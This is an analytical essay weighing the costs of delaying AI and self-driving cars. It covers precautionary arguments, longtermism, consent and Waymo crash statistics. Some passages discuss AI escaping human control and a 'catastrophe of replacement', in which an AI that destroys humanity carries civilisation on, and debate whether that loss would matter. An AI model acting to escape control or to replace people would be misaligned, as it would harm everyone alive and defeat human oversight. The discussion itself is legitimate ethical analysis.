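In his models, Bostrom counts the death of everyone alive as about eight billion deaths at once and weighs them against the deaths that occur while AI is delayed. Many people who want to slow AI think this count leaves out most of what humanity would lose. They also believe no company has the right to take such a risk on everyone's behalf, and many of them think killing people is worse than failing to save them.

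Baum (2014) calls the underlying choice the "great downside dilemma". Society can use a technology that might end civilisation, or do without it and put up with the problems it would have solved. Physicists on the Manhattan Project faced such a choice before the first nuclear test in July 1945, because some of them feared the explosion might ignite the atmosphere. The mathematician Olle Häggström (2025) recounts in *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything* that three of the physicists examined the danger and found ignition very unlikely. In their report, dated 1946, they still called further work on the question highly desirable.

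How much caution people want depends largely on how likely they think disaster is. Geoffrey Irving, a former chief scientist of the UK AI Security Institute, puts the chance that everyone dies because of smarter-than-human AI at about 50 percent. In *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions*, Irving (2026) says he is not claiming precision. He uses the number to express his view that the most basic disagreements about AI safety are unresolved. He expects them to stay that way until it is too late to change course, so he wants a pause now. Some of the people building AI also think the risk is high. Häggström cites a 2023 estimate by Dario Amodei of 10 to 25 percent.

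Barnett's break-even figure for a ten-year pause is a risk reduction of 8.3 percentage points. Someone who starts from a risk of 50 percent needs the pause to remove only a sixth of it, while someone who starts from 2 percent could not justify the pause even if it removed all the risk. These two people could agree about ethics and still disagree about pausing. But several of the arguments for precaution, if they work, also apply to risks far lower than Irving's.

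### Ruin

In *The Precautionary Principle (with Application to the Genetic Modification of Organisms)*, Taleb, Read and colleagues (2014) argue that ordinary cost-benefit analysis does not apply to ruin, a loss that can't be recovered, as when a gambler loses all his money and can't keep playing. On their principle, nobody should take an action suspected of causing severe worldwide harm to health or the environment unless they are nearly certain it is safe, and the people who propose the action have to supply the proof.

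One of their reasons is that small risks add up. A one-in-ten-thousand chance of ruin may look acceptable once, but a society that accepts it has the same reason to accept it again. After 10,000 such risks, the chance of ruin is 63 percent. Häggström applies this to AI. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson coined the term "Faust parameter" for the highest probability of extinction from AI that a person would accept, and set his own at 2 percent. Häggström warns against applying such a figure to each new model. If every release carried a 2 percent risk, humanity would more likely than not be extinct after 35 releases.

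The warning is sound, but it supports limiting the total risk rather than refusing all risk. If the first release carried a 2 percent risk and each later release carried half the risk of the one before, the total would never reach 4 percent. In Bostrom's models, humanity launches superintelligence only once.

Taleb and colleagues also argue that the harm of ruin is infinite because it lasts forever. Any probability of an infinite harm, however small, then outweighs every finite benefit. But if every chance of extinction is infinitely bad, a 50 percent chance is no worse than a 1 percent chance, and nobody has a reason to reduce the risk from one to the other. Häggström points out that even crossing a street has some tiny chance of starting a global catastrophe, as a wrong turn in Sarajevo helped to start the First World War. Taleb and colleagues reply that some risks are practically zero,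 since the Earth has survived trillions of small natural variations. That is sensible, but it makes the decision depend on probabilities again, which the appeal to infinity was supposed to avoid. Treating extinction as an enormous but finite loss would justify great caution without these difficulties.

Taleb and colleagues' distinction between local and systemic harm is more useful. Harm is local if it stays where it starts, and systemic if it spreads through connected systems until it could affect everything. A pedestrian who misjudges the traffic doesn't cause pedestrians elsewhere to do the same. Small-scale nuclear power can do great damage, but only within a region, so they would let governments weigh its costs and benefits in the usual way. They see no systemic risk in vaccines, and describe the harm from most recalled drugs, including thalidomide, as local. A critic of fast AI development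 can therefore accept everything Gieringer and RAND say about drugs and cars and still refuse to apply the same method to superintelligence.

The distinction is also a reply to Frazier and Thierer, who want real-world results to decide policy instead of speculative fears. People can learn from a local failure because most of them survive it, but the evidence from a total failure arrives too late for anyone to use. For the same reason, Taleb and colleagues think doubts about the experts' models should make people more careful. Greater uncertainty makes both extremely good and extremely bad outcomes more likely, and an extremely good outcome cannot compensate for ruin.

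Taleb and colleagues' main example should make readers wary, however. They put genetically modified crops in the forbidden class, and compared the argument that such crops prevent famine to urging people to play Russian roulette to escape poverty. *'We simply do not know'*, a later paper on regulation under uncertainty, says modified crops and nuclear power now "look badly out of date" as examples for this kind of reasoning. Taleb and colleagues could answer that surviving so far does not prove the crops safe, but that is true of nearly every new technology, so someone still has to explain how a particular one could cause ruin. For AI, the explanation is that a system more capable than people might escape their control. The ruin argument assumes this is possible and adds no evidence for it.

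### Sunstein's objection

Cass Sunstein, a legal scholar, argues that precaution of this kind forbids everything. In *The Paralyzing Principle*, Sunstein (2002) accepts weak versions of the precautionary principle, such as the 1992 Rio Declaration, under which a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against serious environmental damage. He objects to the strong version, which requires regulation whenever there is a possible risk to health, safety or the environment, even if the evidence is speculative and the cost is high.

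In *Beyond the Precautionary Principle*, Sunstein (2003) concludes that the strong principle "leads in no directions at all", because both regulating and failing to regulate can create risks. His most familiar example is the drug lag, where a rule against creating risks would forbid both long testing and hasty approval. A ban on nuclear power may lead a country to burn more coal. Even spending money on safety creates a risk, because poorer people tend to be less healthy. A stricter limit on arsenic in American drinking water would have cost over $200 million a year and might have saved as few as six lives. On the lowest estimate Sunstein cites, every $7 million spent on regulation leads to one death through lost income, so the limit could have killed almost 30 people a year. He does not endorse that estimate, and says only that a strictly precautionary regulator could not ignore it.

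This objection is very strong against "better safe than sorry" as a general rule, but much weaker against a rule that covers only ruin. Taleb and colleagues reply that Sunstein fails to separate local harm from global ruin. If launching superintelligence could kill everyone and waiting could not, their rule clearly favors waiting, however many people die in the meantime. Sunstein himself leaves room for a revised principle under which regulators pay careful attention to unlikely catastrophes, provided they weigh the risks on every side.

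There is a serious objection to the rule only if waiting can also end in ruin. An illustration of Binder's model assumes a 0.1 percent yearly risk of extinction from other causes. At that rate, the cumulative risk over a thousand years is 63 percent, so the argument that small risks add up is also a strong argument against a permanent ban. Over ten years the cumulative risk is only about 1 percent, so the argument is weak against a pause.

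Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, two prominent advocates of stopping AI, hold that if anyone builds superintelligence, everyone dies. In a passage that Häggström quotes, Bostrom replies that one could equally say "if nobody builds it, everyone dies," since every individual dies under the status quo too. Taleb and colleagues would not accept the parallel. They say an individual life has to end at some point, while the system that individuals belong to can continue more or less indefinitely. People who die in the ordinary way are survived by their children and grandchildren, but extinction leaves no survivors.

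The two sides disagree about whether it is the people now alive or humanity that has to survive. If only the people now alive matter, extinction is no more final than eight billion ordinary deaths, although it comes decades sooner. The ruin argument also depends on the claim that humanity's future has value of its own.

### Planning for the worst case

Maximin is a more modest rule that does not depend on infinite harm. It means choosing the option whose worst outcome is least bad, and it is meant for cases in which nobody can give meaningful probabilities. An article in Lawfare recommends it for AI, arguing that governments should not wait for precise estimates when a technology carries a real risk of catastrophe.

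*‘We simply do not know’* illustrates the maximin rule with an example from the philosopher Stephen Gardiner. One option leads either to $100 or to being shot, and the other either to $50 or to a slap on the wrist. A person with no idea of the odds should take the second, because the extra $50 isn't worth the chance of being shot. Following John Rawls, Gardiner holds that maximin makes sense when nobody has reliable probabilities, when some outcomes are unacceptable, and when the chooser cares little about gains beyond what the safe option guarantees.

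AI plausibly meets the first two conditions, but the cost-of-delay argument is in effect a claim that it fails the third. *‘We simply do not know’* notes that eliminating AI's worst cases would also mean losing "extraordinary gains in terms of money, health, safety and more". This objection is strong against a ban, whereas a pause only postpones the gains. A 25-year-old loses fairly little by waiting, but an 85-year-old may lose everything. Maximin has no single answer for the two of them, because the older person's worst outcomes include dying just before a cure arrives.

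Formal versions of precaution also conflict with other reasonable principles of choice, as Martin Peterson has proved and Stewart (2024) develops further in *Deep Uncertainty and Incommensurability*. One version rules out the option more likely to lead to catastrophe, and treats two options as equally acceptable if the chance of catastrophe is the same. Suppose two ways of launching an AI both carry a 1 percent chance of extinction. The first has a 90 percent chance of curing cancer and a 9 percent chance of achieving nothing, and the second reverses these odds. The first is plainly better, but the rule permits either. Stewart acknowledges that a defender could drop the part about equal chances and use the benefits to break ties, but he proves a similar conflict for a version of the rule without that part. His results hold even if people cannot compare all the probabilities or all the outcomes.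 They count against rules that put avoiding catastrophe before everything else, but still allow someone to give catastrophe a very large weight.

### Future people

*Astronomical Waste* (Bostrom, 2003) gave an influential answer to how large the weight should be. It begins with a cost-of-delay argument far more extreme than Barnett's. The group of galaxies around the Milky Way contains roughly 10¹³ stars. If each could support ten billion people, 10²³ people could live there at once, and for every second of delay in settling these stars, over ten trillion potential people would never live. This appears to make faster technology more urgent than anything else.

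Bostrom then draws the opposite conclusion. Galaxies last for billions of years, so a delay of a few decades wastes a tiny fraction of what is possible, while extinction wastes all of it. He calculates that lowering the risk of extinction by one percentage point would be worth a delay of over 10 million years. This follows from how long galaxies last, since 10 million years is 1 percent of a billion years. By the same reasoning, a ten-year pause is worthwhile if it lowers the risk by a millionth of a percentage point. Barnett requires a reduction about eight million times larger.

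The calculation assumes that future lives would be worth living, that their value adds up, and that a life counts equally whenever it is lived. Bostrom says the conclusion would survive some discounting of the future, but it would not survive the rates economists usually use. If people value everything 1 percent less for each year it is postponed, a one-year delay makes the whole future worth 1 percent less. Reducing the risk by one percentage point then justifies about one year of delay instead of ten million. Many philosophers think it wrong to care less about people just because they live later, so they would object to avoiding the conclusion this way.

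A critic also doesn't need numbers as large as Bostrom's. The table shows how much a ten-year pause must lower the risk of extinction to outweigh the 680 million deaths that Barnett assumes it would cause, depending on how bad it would be to lose all later generations. The last row uses Bostrom's reasoning instead.

| Badness of losing all later generations | Break-even risk reduction |
|---|---|
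| No weight | 8.3 points |
| As bad as the deaths of everyone now alive | 4.1 points |
| Nine times as bad | 0.83 points |
| Bostrom's reasoning, with a future of a billion years | 0.000001 points |

Even the third row would change Barnett's verdict on a ten-year pause that lowers the risk by one percentage point. The pause would be worthwhile to someone who thinks that losing every later generation would be nine times as bad as the deaths of everyone alive.

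Katja Grace, who researches the risks of AI, makes a similar claim about regulation. In *Live disagreements with people around me*, a list of points she says she wrote very quickly in November, Grace (2026) disagrees with colleagues who worry about regulating AI too much. She calls the stakes of over-regulation "minuscule compared to the stakes of underregulating". She thinks badly designed rules do little to change this, because they usually cause unintended slowing, which she counts as over-regulation.

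Whether Grace's word "minuscule" is fair depends on whose lives count and how many deaths AI would prevent. If only people now alive count, and AI would have prevented every death, a needless ten-year pause would kill 680 million people and a catastrophe would kill 8.2 billion, only 12 times as many. A strict rule with less than a one-in-twelve chance of averting the catastrophe would then do more harm than good. If AI would have prevented only 1 percent of deaths, a catastrophe would kill about 1,200 times as many people as the pause, and "minuscule" is fair. It is also fair if later generations have anything like the weight Bostrom gives them. But Grace's point about badly designed rules does not hold for a rule that pushes development into secret or less careful projects, because that rule would make a catastrophe more likely as well as slowing AI down.

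### Would AI successors make up for the loss?

In *Why I reject the longtermist argument against accelerating AI*, Barnett (2026) offers a reply that accepts the value of the far future. Barnett says the argument in *Astronomical Waste* applies to an asteroid, which would leave a dead planet, but not to AI. An AI that destroyed humanity would presumably continue to exist, build a civilisation and perhaps settle the stars. This "catastrophe of replacement", as Barnett calls it, would be an absolute disaster for the eight billion people alive, but intelligent life from Earth would still have its future. The possible deaths of eight billion people can then be weighed against the billions of lives AI might save or improve.

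He accepts that some delays would pass this test. Waiting a year to lower the risk of extinction by ten percentage points seems clearly worthwhile to him. But he thinks the actual risk is very low and that delay would hardly reduce it.

Readers of the essay found several gaps in the argument about replacement. Toby Tremlett pointed out that AI could contribute to extinction before it could keep itself running. If someone used it to design a disease that killed everyone, the power stations would fail and the AI would stop too. Another reader, who writes as Denkenberger, objected that the argument works only if a future run by AI would be almost exactly as valuable as one run by people. This objection is very strong because, with 10²³ future lives at stake, a difference of one part in a trillion is worth 100 billion lives, more than ten times the number of people now alive.

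Barnett answered that preventing an AI takeover would only postpone the loss of human control, and that the delay would be brief compared with billions of years. Denkenberger agreed, but noted that this answer requires certainty that humanity would eventually lose control. If there is a 1 percent chance that humanity would keep control permanently, the expected stakes fall from 10²³ lives to 10²¹, which makes no practical difference.

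AI successors might also have no experiences at all, a possibility Bostrom has described as "a Disneyland without children". Barnett thinks this objection assumes without justification that only biological brains can support consciousness. He may be right, but the objection requires only reasonable doubt that the successors would be conscious. Someone who thinks there is a 10 percent chance that they would feel nothing must expect to lose a tenth of the future's value.

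Barnett's better and more general point is that nobody can predict the effects of a policy over billions of years, and that nobody would accept a catastrophic war now because someone calculated that it would bring enormous benefits in the distant future. It is hard to know even whether a future run by people would be better than one run by AI, and if a calculation multiplies 10²³ lives by a guess, the guess determines the answer. Häggström, who is sympathetic to longtermism (the view that the far future should weigh heavily in present decisions), has also come to think it "an impractical detour" in arguments about AI. He sees no need to argue about people a million years from now if AI may kill everyone by 2030. A one-in-a-million risk of killing everyone now alive amounts to 8,000 expected deaths, which he calls "an awful lot of corpses" for a single product.

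Others hold the person-affecting view, on which nobody is wronged by never being born. Bostrom wrote in his 2003 paper that, on this view, extinction would take an average of perhaps 40 years from each living person, a disaster comparable to poverty, hunger and disease. If some people now alive might survive long enough to benefit from a cure for ageing, a person-affecting utilitarian would have to balance the risk of dying of old age against the risk of dying in a catastrophe. Bostrom weighs these two risks in his 2026 models. The models are less of a reversal than Häggström suggests, although Bostrom has certainly changed which of the two views he focuses on.

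### Consent

Häggström's main argument is about permission. He imagines a family whose taxi has to stop at a rising drawbridge. The driver offers to jump the gap, which would save five minutes but carry a 1 percent chance of killing everyone in the car. The family would refuse, but at least the driver asked. Häggström says AI companies are risking eight billion lives and have asked almost none of the people concerned.

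Häggström doesn't think the medical rule of informed consent can simply be extended to such cases. If everyone affected by a project could veto it, no large project would ever go ahead. Without a veto, some people would bear the risk without having agreed to it, and the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson argues that it would be wrong to call this informed consent. Häggström asks instead for collective consent through democratic elections in which AI risk is a central issue and voters understand it. In his response to Bostrom's 2026 paper, he sets the minimum at "a solid majority of the world's population" and calls it shockingly elitist that Bostrom doesn't mention consent.

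Häggström also doubts that people want the bargain Bostrom describes. He thinks most people would reject even a 1 percent risk of an AI catastrophe in exchange for a chance to live to 1,000, though this is a guess. He cites polls suggesting that most people in Western countries want to slow the race to superintelligence, but someone can want that and still accept some risk in return for a cure for ageing.

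A supporter of speed can reply that if a launch needs consent, a delay does too. People who are dying now have not agreed to wait, and nobody asks them whether they would prefer a faster, riskier course.

We usually need people's permission to put them in danger, but not to withhold a benefit from them. The AIDS patients who protested outside the FDA in 1988 wanted to take drugs that endangered mainly themselves. They had a strong claim, because a dying person is entitled to risk their own life. But the risks of launching superintelligence cannot be restricted to volunteers, and a dying person's wish to go ahead doesn't give anyone permission to endanger a healthy child who would prefer to wait.

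But majority consent would not show that a decision was fair to the minority. On Barnett's numbers, about 8 percent of people would die during a ten-year pause, so more than nine in ten voters could expect to survive it. They could vote for a delay that suited them at the expense of the rest, most of them old or ill. A majority could also impose a risk on people who refused it. If two of the three passengers in the taxi wanted to jump the gap, most of us would still think the driver should stop. A vote would still make the decision more legitimate than if a company took it alone.

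No worldwide election on AI is in prospect, so requiring one amounts to a ban for the foreseeable future. Häggström treats waiting as the default that needs no permission. One reason to do so is that a society that waits can still decide differently next year, an option that extinction would rule out. But the decision to wait is just as final for people who die during that year.

### Killing and failing to save

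When Andreessen uses the word "murder", he assumes that keeping a life-saving AI from people is the same as killing them. Philosophers distinguish between doing harm, such as pushing a child into a pond, and allowing it, such as walking past a child who is drowning. Most people think the first is worse, even if the child dies in both cases.

The philosopher James Rachels doubted that the difference between killing and letting die matters in itself. In his best-known example, a man drowns his young cousin in the bath to get an inheritance. A second man plans to do the same to his own cousin, but the child slips, hits his head and drowns while the man watches. The second man seems as bad as the first. But both men want the child dead, while people who want to slow AI don't want patients to die. The example suggests that allowing a death can be as bad as killing when the motive is equally bad,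 but leaves open whether the two are equal when the motive is good.

If the distinction between causing and allowing deaths does matter, it favours caution. A company whose AI destroyed humanity would have killed people, whereas a company that held back would have allowed people to die of disease. If causing a death counts twice as much as allowing one, a ten-year pause needs to lower the risk by only 4.1 percentage points, instead of 8.3, to be justified. If it counts ten times as much, 0.83 points is enough.

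A law against AI development is harder to classify than a company's own decision to wait. A scientist who retires a year before finding a cure has killed nobody. Someone who holds a gun to a surgeon's head to prevent an operation has done something much closer to killing the patient, even though the disease is the direct cause of death. A ban looks more like the second case, because the state would use force to stop people who were trying to help. Andreessen's charge is strongest here, and an advocate of a ban cannot answer it just by saying that disease caused the deaths.

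A better answer is that the surgeon endangers only the patient. Suppose the operation required a machine that might blow up the hospital. A guard who switched the machine off would not be a murderer, even if the patient died and the machine would have worked. We would judge the guard by whether there was good reason to think the machine dangerous. Whether a ban wrongs the sick similarly depends on how dangerous the launch would be and how much the delay would reduce that danger, so the distinction between doing and allowing cannot settle the question without an estimate of the risk.

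For a government, the distinction between causing and allowing harm can even favor permitting a launch, since permitting it only allows whatever harm the company does, while forbidding it actively prevents help. Few people would excuse a government on that ground, because protecting citizens from one another is part of its job. If the FDA had approved thalidomide, it would not have poisoned anyone itself, but the public would rightly have held it responsible.

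Negligence is a fairer charge than murder against officials who delay a technology without trying to find out how many people the delay will kill. "Murder" would fit an official who blocked a proven cure because they wanted the patients to die.

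## How many lives delay has cost on the road

Automated vehicles give officials their best chance to learn how many people a delay kills. Governments record nearly every road death, the cars already carry passengers, and Waymo publishes its crash data and mileage. By the end of June 2026, its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver in and around Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta.

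### Waymo's record

On its safety data page, Waymo compares its number of crashes with the number human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas. The counts below are calculated from the percentages and differences it reports.

| Type of crash | Expected with human drivers | Waymo | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Someone injured | 1,024 | 183 | 82% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 437 | 80 | 82% |
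| Someone seriously injured or killed | 58 | 3 | 95% |

Waymo counts all of its crashes, whoever was at fault. The human figures come from police records for the counties where Waymo operates, divided by the miles people drive there in passenger vehicles. Waymo leaves out freeways, where its cars have driven little, and gives more weight to the districts where its cars drive most, because dense districts have more crashes. It also raises the human injury figure to allow for the 32 percent of injury crashes that nobody reports to the police. Without that last adjustment, which favors Waymo, the reduction in injury crashes would still be about 74 percent.

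Waymo's cars avoided the most injury crashes at intersections, where they had 15 and human drivers would have had 404. The reduction was smallest in rear-end collisions, with 88 instead of 169, perhaps because a careful car can do little to avoid being hit from behind. Koopman worried that a fleet could protect its passengers but endanger pedestrians. Waymo's cars had seven crashes that injured pedestrians, while human drivers would have had about 93.

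The method comes from Waymo's own researchers. Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues (2025) applied it to the first 56.7 million miles in *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks*. An earlier paper by the same group had found an 80 percent reduction in injury crashes over 7.1 million miles. The estimate has barely changed since then, while the distance has grown almost fortyfold.

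An outside group, the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), has reached nearly the same figure. IIHS, a research body funded by American insurers, examined the crash reports that companies sent to NHTSA between 2021 and 2024, removing duplicates and scrapes that an ordinary driver would never have reported. Its *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) found that Waymo's cars had 81 percent fewer injury crashes than human drivers over about 50 million driverless miles. For all crashes serious enough to report to the police, the reduction was 68 percent, but it varied a lot by city. It was 76 percent in Phoenix and 35 percent in San Francisco, while in Austin, where the sample was small, Waymo did slightly worse than human drivers.

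The institute still had to rely on Waymo for the mileage, and no other company publishes its own. These results are therefore about Waymo and provide little evidence of how safe its competitors are. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) avoids the need for mileage by comparing the mix of crash types across all the companies that report to NHTSA. Its results agree with Waymo's on intersection and single-vehicle crashes, but this method can't show how often any company's cars crash.

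Koopman and Widen suspected that automated fleets might look safe only because the cars are new. The insurer Swiss Re tested this with Waymo, using insurance claims from 25 million miles of driving. Waymo's cars had 92 percent fewer injury claims than human-driven cars in general, and 90 percent fewer than human-driven cars from model years 2018 to 2021. Newer equipment therefore explains very little of the difference.

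Nobody can make the same comparison with sober, attentive drivers, because there is no record of how many miles they drive, but a rough calculation suggests the result would be similar. If alcohol is involved in the same share of serious-injury crashes as fatal ones, excluding alcohol-related crashes would lower the human figure from 58 to about 41, and Waymo's three would still be 93 percent fewer. Other limits are harder to correct for, since none of the five areas gets much snow and the comparison doesn't adjust for the time of day.

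### Why there is no death rate yet

At NHTSA's rate of 1.10 deaths per 100 million miles, human drivers would cause about three deaths in 271 million miles. A fleet exactly as dangerous as human drivers would have no deaths over that distance about 5 percent of the time, and exactly one about 15 percent of the time. A fleet 80 percent safer would have exactly one death about 33 percent of the time, so a single death would be weak evidence either way. Waymo gives no separate figure for deaths, saying it hasn't driven far enough.

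If the cars are 80 percent safer, the difference in deaths should start to stand out from chance at around 500 million miles. Human drivers would cause five or six deaths over that distance, and the cars about one. At roughly 4 million miles a week, Waymo would get there in the second half of 2027. Detecting a car that is 10 percent safer would take 35 billion miles, because smaller differences need far more data. But 500 million miles would only show that the cars cause fewer deaths, and it would take billions of miles to work out whether the reduction is 60 percent or 90 percent.

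Researchers use serious-injury crashes in the meantime because they are about 19 times as common as deaths. Waymo had three such crashes where human drivers would have had 58. Allowing for chance alone, the true reduction could be anywhere from about 85 to 99 percent. The category includes deaths because otherwise a fleet whose worst crashes always killed someone would appear to have no serious crashes.

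Deaths may not fall by the same proportion as serious injuries. Waymo points out that the main causes of fatal crashes are speeding, drunk or distracted driving, and passengers without seat belts, and its cars are built to prevent all of these. Its researchers also simulated fatal crashes that had happened in Chandler, Arizona, with the software replacing each driver in turn. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started it, and 82 percent when it replaced the other driver. These are the company's own simulations of crashes in one place, so they can't substitute for a record of actual deaths. Still, an 80 percent reduction in deaths seems a reasonable guess for city streets, though nobody has comparable evidence for freeways or country roads.

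The estimate of 841 injury crashes avoided also assumes that a person would otherwise have driven each of Waymo's miles. Streetsblog NYC (2026) objects that the cars haven't replaced the dangerous car trips in the cities where they operate. If a passenger would have taken the bus, the robotaxi added a car to the road. If robotaxis have 82 percent fewer injury crashes per mile than human drivers, a robotaxi mile reduces injury crashes as long as it replaces more than 0.18 miles of human driving. Most rides probably replace more than that, but the number of crashes they prevent could be well below 841.

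### The dispute in New York

New York City is the clearest case of a government keeping these cars off the road. In August 2025 the city let Waymo test eight of them with a driver at the wheel and no passengers. The city and state permits expired on 31 March 2026 (Streetsblog NYC, 2026). Governor Kathy Hochul had proposed in January to allow commercial services elsewhere in the state, but she withdrew the plan a month later after politicians, unions and the taxi industry objected (Popa, *New York City has defeated Waymo*, 2026).

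The test had no reported crashes, but that is weak evidence of safety. If the eight cars had driven as much as Waymo's ordinary robotaxis, they would have covered about 250,000 miles before the permits ran out. At the average rate for human drivers in Waymo's other cities, there would be about one injury crash over that distance. The test cars also had human drivers ready to step in.

In July 2026 a transport research programme at Hunter College, led by the former New York City traffic commissioner Sam Schwartz, published a critical report with the campaign group Open Plans. Open Plans' *Robotaxis in New York City Could Spike Congestion* summarises the report's argument that Waymo should have to be safer than professional drivers, rather than the average driver, because robotaxis would mostly replace professionals, who crash less than the public. The report found that Waymo had 67 percent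 fewer injury crashes per mile than New York's taxis and ride-hail cars, but one and a half times as many crashes that killed or seriously injured someone.

The researchers were right to compare Waymo with the drivers its cars would replace. But *Are Waymo robotaxis actually safer than NYC Uber and taxi drivers?* (Nessen, 2026) reports that the finding about serious crashes rested on only three crashes involving Waymos and 16 involving the city's for-hire vehicles. With so few crashes, Waymo's true rate could be anywhere from a third of the for-hire rate to more than four times it. *Are Waymos Really More Dangerous?* (Miller, 2026) describes one of the three. An empty Waymo was waiting at a red light in San Francisco when a Tesla driver going 98 miles per hour hit the line of stopped cars. The crash killed someone in another car, which then bumped the Waymo.

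The data on human drivers had a worse problem. The researchers retracted their safety comparison because of discrepancies in the city's data on serious crashes involving for-hire vehicles. *War over robotaxis in NYC heats up after retracted Waymo report* (Nessen, 2026) reports that, in the revised version, Waymo had 62 percent fewer injury crashes than the for-hire vehicles and 87 percent fewer crashes with a serious injury or death. The correction changed Waymo's rate of serious crashes from 1.5 times the for-hire rate to 0.13 times.

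The revised figures are smaller than Waymo's own 82 and 95 percent, as expected if professionals drive better than the public. They are still based on comparing Waymo's cars in other cities with human drivers in New York, where the streets and weather are different. Waymo itself had warned against applying its record in one place to another when the comparison was unfavorable to it. Schwartz now expects robotaxis to be safer than professional drivers "at some point". He worries more about what will happen when ten companies compete in the city, and whether they will all keep to the speed limit as Waymo does.

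The obvious way to settle the matter would be to gather evidence in New York. Kovacevich (2026), in *U.S. Should Scale Autonomous Vehicles Thoughtfully, Not Slam the Brakes*, proposes a longer test with more cars and public reporting. This is sensible even if one distrusts Waymo's figures, because the city can't learn how the cars perform there unless they drive there.

### Jobs, traffic and transit

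The opposition is more about jobs than safety. City Journal says concern about drivers' jobs keeps robotaxis illegal in New York. In a July 2026 column for Reason, the broadcaster John Stossel quotes Luis Sepulveda, a state senator who wants to require a human driver in every hired car. Sepulveda fears the loss of more than 100,000 jobs "almost overnight". The city has nearly 120,000 for-hire vehicles, so a loss of that size is plausible in the long run, but not overnight, because Waymo has fewer than 4,000 cars in the whole country.

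Sepulveda also suggests that Waymo should pay for the disruption to drivers. Stossel compares this to a mafia demand, but it is a better idea than the ban. If the cars are as safe and profitable as their supporters say, a levy could compensate the drivers without denying passengers a safer ride.

The retraction did not affect the report's argument about congestion. A Waymo drives 1.71 miles for every mile a passenger travels, compared with 1.49 for a New York ride-hail car, because it drives more miles empty. The difference could grow in New York if the cars can't park as often there. Waymo's cars in California spend 58 percent of their waiting time parked, and the researchers calculated that the cars would drive 37 percent more empty miles if they could park for only 33 percent of that time.

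Extra traffic is bad for everyone on the street, but it cancels little of the safety benefit. If robotaxis have 87 percent fewer serious crashes per mile and drive 15 percent more miles for the same trips, they still have about 85 percent fewer serious crashes overall. The benefit would be smaller if they drew passengers from the subway. Open Plans' page for the revised report, *How Would For-Hire Autonomous Vehicles Impact NYC?*, recommends considering fees, control over licences and limits on robotaxis in districts with good public transport. Any of these would deal with congestion more directly than keeping the cars out.

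Zipper raised a different objection at a conference that Schwartz helped to organise. In Streetsblog NYC's *A Solution, But To What Problem?* (2026), he notes that crashes killed 205 people in New York City in 2025, the fewest since 1910, without any robotaxis. He argues that a company that mainly wanted to save lives would go to rural areas, where many people die in single-car crashes and there are few other ways to get around. This is a fair criticism of the industry's motives, but it doesn't justify a ban, because keeping Waymo out of New York won't send it to rural areas.

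The ban applies only in New York, which limits how many deaths it can cause. Stossel told Sepulveda that his bill would kill more people than three notorious serial killers, who murdered about 80 between them, and said that politicians who delay the cars "have blood on their hands". But his evidence, that crashes kill 100 Americans a day, covers the whole country. If robotaxis did a tenth of the city's driving and were 80 percent safer, they would prevent about 16 of its 205 road deaths each year, so the ban would take five years to cause 80 deaths. Robotaxis are also a long way from doing a tenth of the driving. A first fleet of 1,000 cars would drive about 52 million miles a year and save perhaps half a life, though it would also prevent about ten serious-injury crashes if it did as well as Waymo's cars do elsewhere.

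Both sides are still campaigning. *Waymo-Backed Group Wrangles Big Names to Sell Albany on Self-Driving Cars* (Jefferson, 2026) describes a Waymo-supported group that launched in September with several well-known New York politicians to get self-driving cars into the state.

### California's freeway ban

California imposed a much narrower restriction on 11 November 2026, when its Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo from freeways. *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* (Paoletto, 2026) reports that the department acted because the cars kept entering construction zones despite earlier corrections. On 5 November, three Waymo cars had driven into a stretch of US Route 101 closed for construction, according to *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (Associated Press, 2026). In another incident, a Waymo on Interstate 280 tried to pass highway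 patrol cars holding back traffic. Waymo replied that the incidents near the construction site had caused no injuries or collisions.

Waymo then stopped freeway driving everywhere. Aguilar Prieto (2026) reports in *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars* that the company had offered freeway rides in only five of its 13 operating areas. The pause was its second on freeways that year, according to Potter in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*. Potter also describes the order as a change to Waymo's permit, with conditions for getting freeway access back.

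Waymo's safety record can't show whether the department was right, because the comparison with human drivers leaves out freeways. But by a rough calculation, the ban can't cause many deaths. Even if all of Waymo's 4 million weekly miles had been on freeways, people driving those miles instead would cause about two deaths a year. The real number must be far lower, since most of Waymo's driving is on city streets, where it continues. A single car that ran into a road crew could cause more deaths than a year of the ban. Three cars from one fleet also made the same mistake in the same closure, the kind of shared fault Koopman and Widen warned about.

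This is a good example of caution with little downside. The state restricted only the kind of driving that had gone wrong, and can lift the restriction once Waymo fixes the fault. Someone who fully accepts RAND's argument against waiting could still support the restriction.

### What the 2017 bills could have changed

In the Washington Examiner, Frazier and Thierer mention the failure of the two federal bills in 2017 alongside the 278,000 people who died on American roads from 2018 to 2024. They don't say how many of those people would have lived if self-driving cars had been introduced earlier. We can use Waymo's safety record and mileage to put limits on that number.

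Americans drove about 22 trillion miles in those seven years, so 278,000 deaths is about 1.24 per 100 million miles. An automated car that is 80 percent safer saves about one life for every 100 million miles it drives in place of a person. Waymo's cars drove about 50 million driverless miles in the period, so at that rate they saved about half a life. To prevent 1 percent of the 278,000 deaths, automated cars would have had to drive about 280 billion miles, roughly a thousand times as far as Waymo had driven by June 2026.

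Estimating how many miles a federal law would have added requires judgement, but the small number of capable cars limits the range. At the start of 2018, no company ran a driverless service for the public. According to IIHS, Waymo opened its first in Phoenix in 2020, followed by San Francisco in 2022, Los Angeles in 2023 and a limited service in Austin in 2024. By 2026 Waymo had just under 4,000 cars, each driving about 1,000 miles a week.

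| What the law achieves | Automated miles, 2018–2024 | Extra lives saved |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 50 million | 0 |
| Waymo grows as it did, but one year earlier | 171 million | about 1 |
| Waymo grows as it did, but two years earlier | about 380 million | about 3 |
| 4,000 cars drive for all seven years | 1.5 billion | about 14 |
| 100,000 cars drive for all seven years | 36 billion | about 360 |

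The second row uses the 170.7 million miles that Waymo had driven by December 2025, and the third projects its mileage to the end of 2026 at the current pace. The bills' failure can reasonably be blamed for a delay of about one or two years at most, which puts the likely death toll between zero and three.

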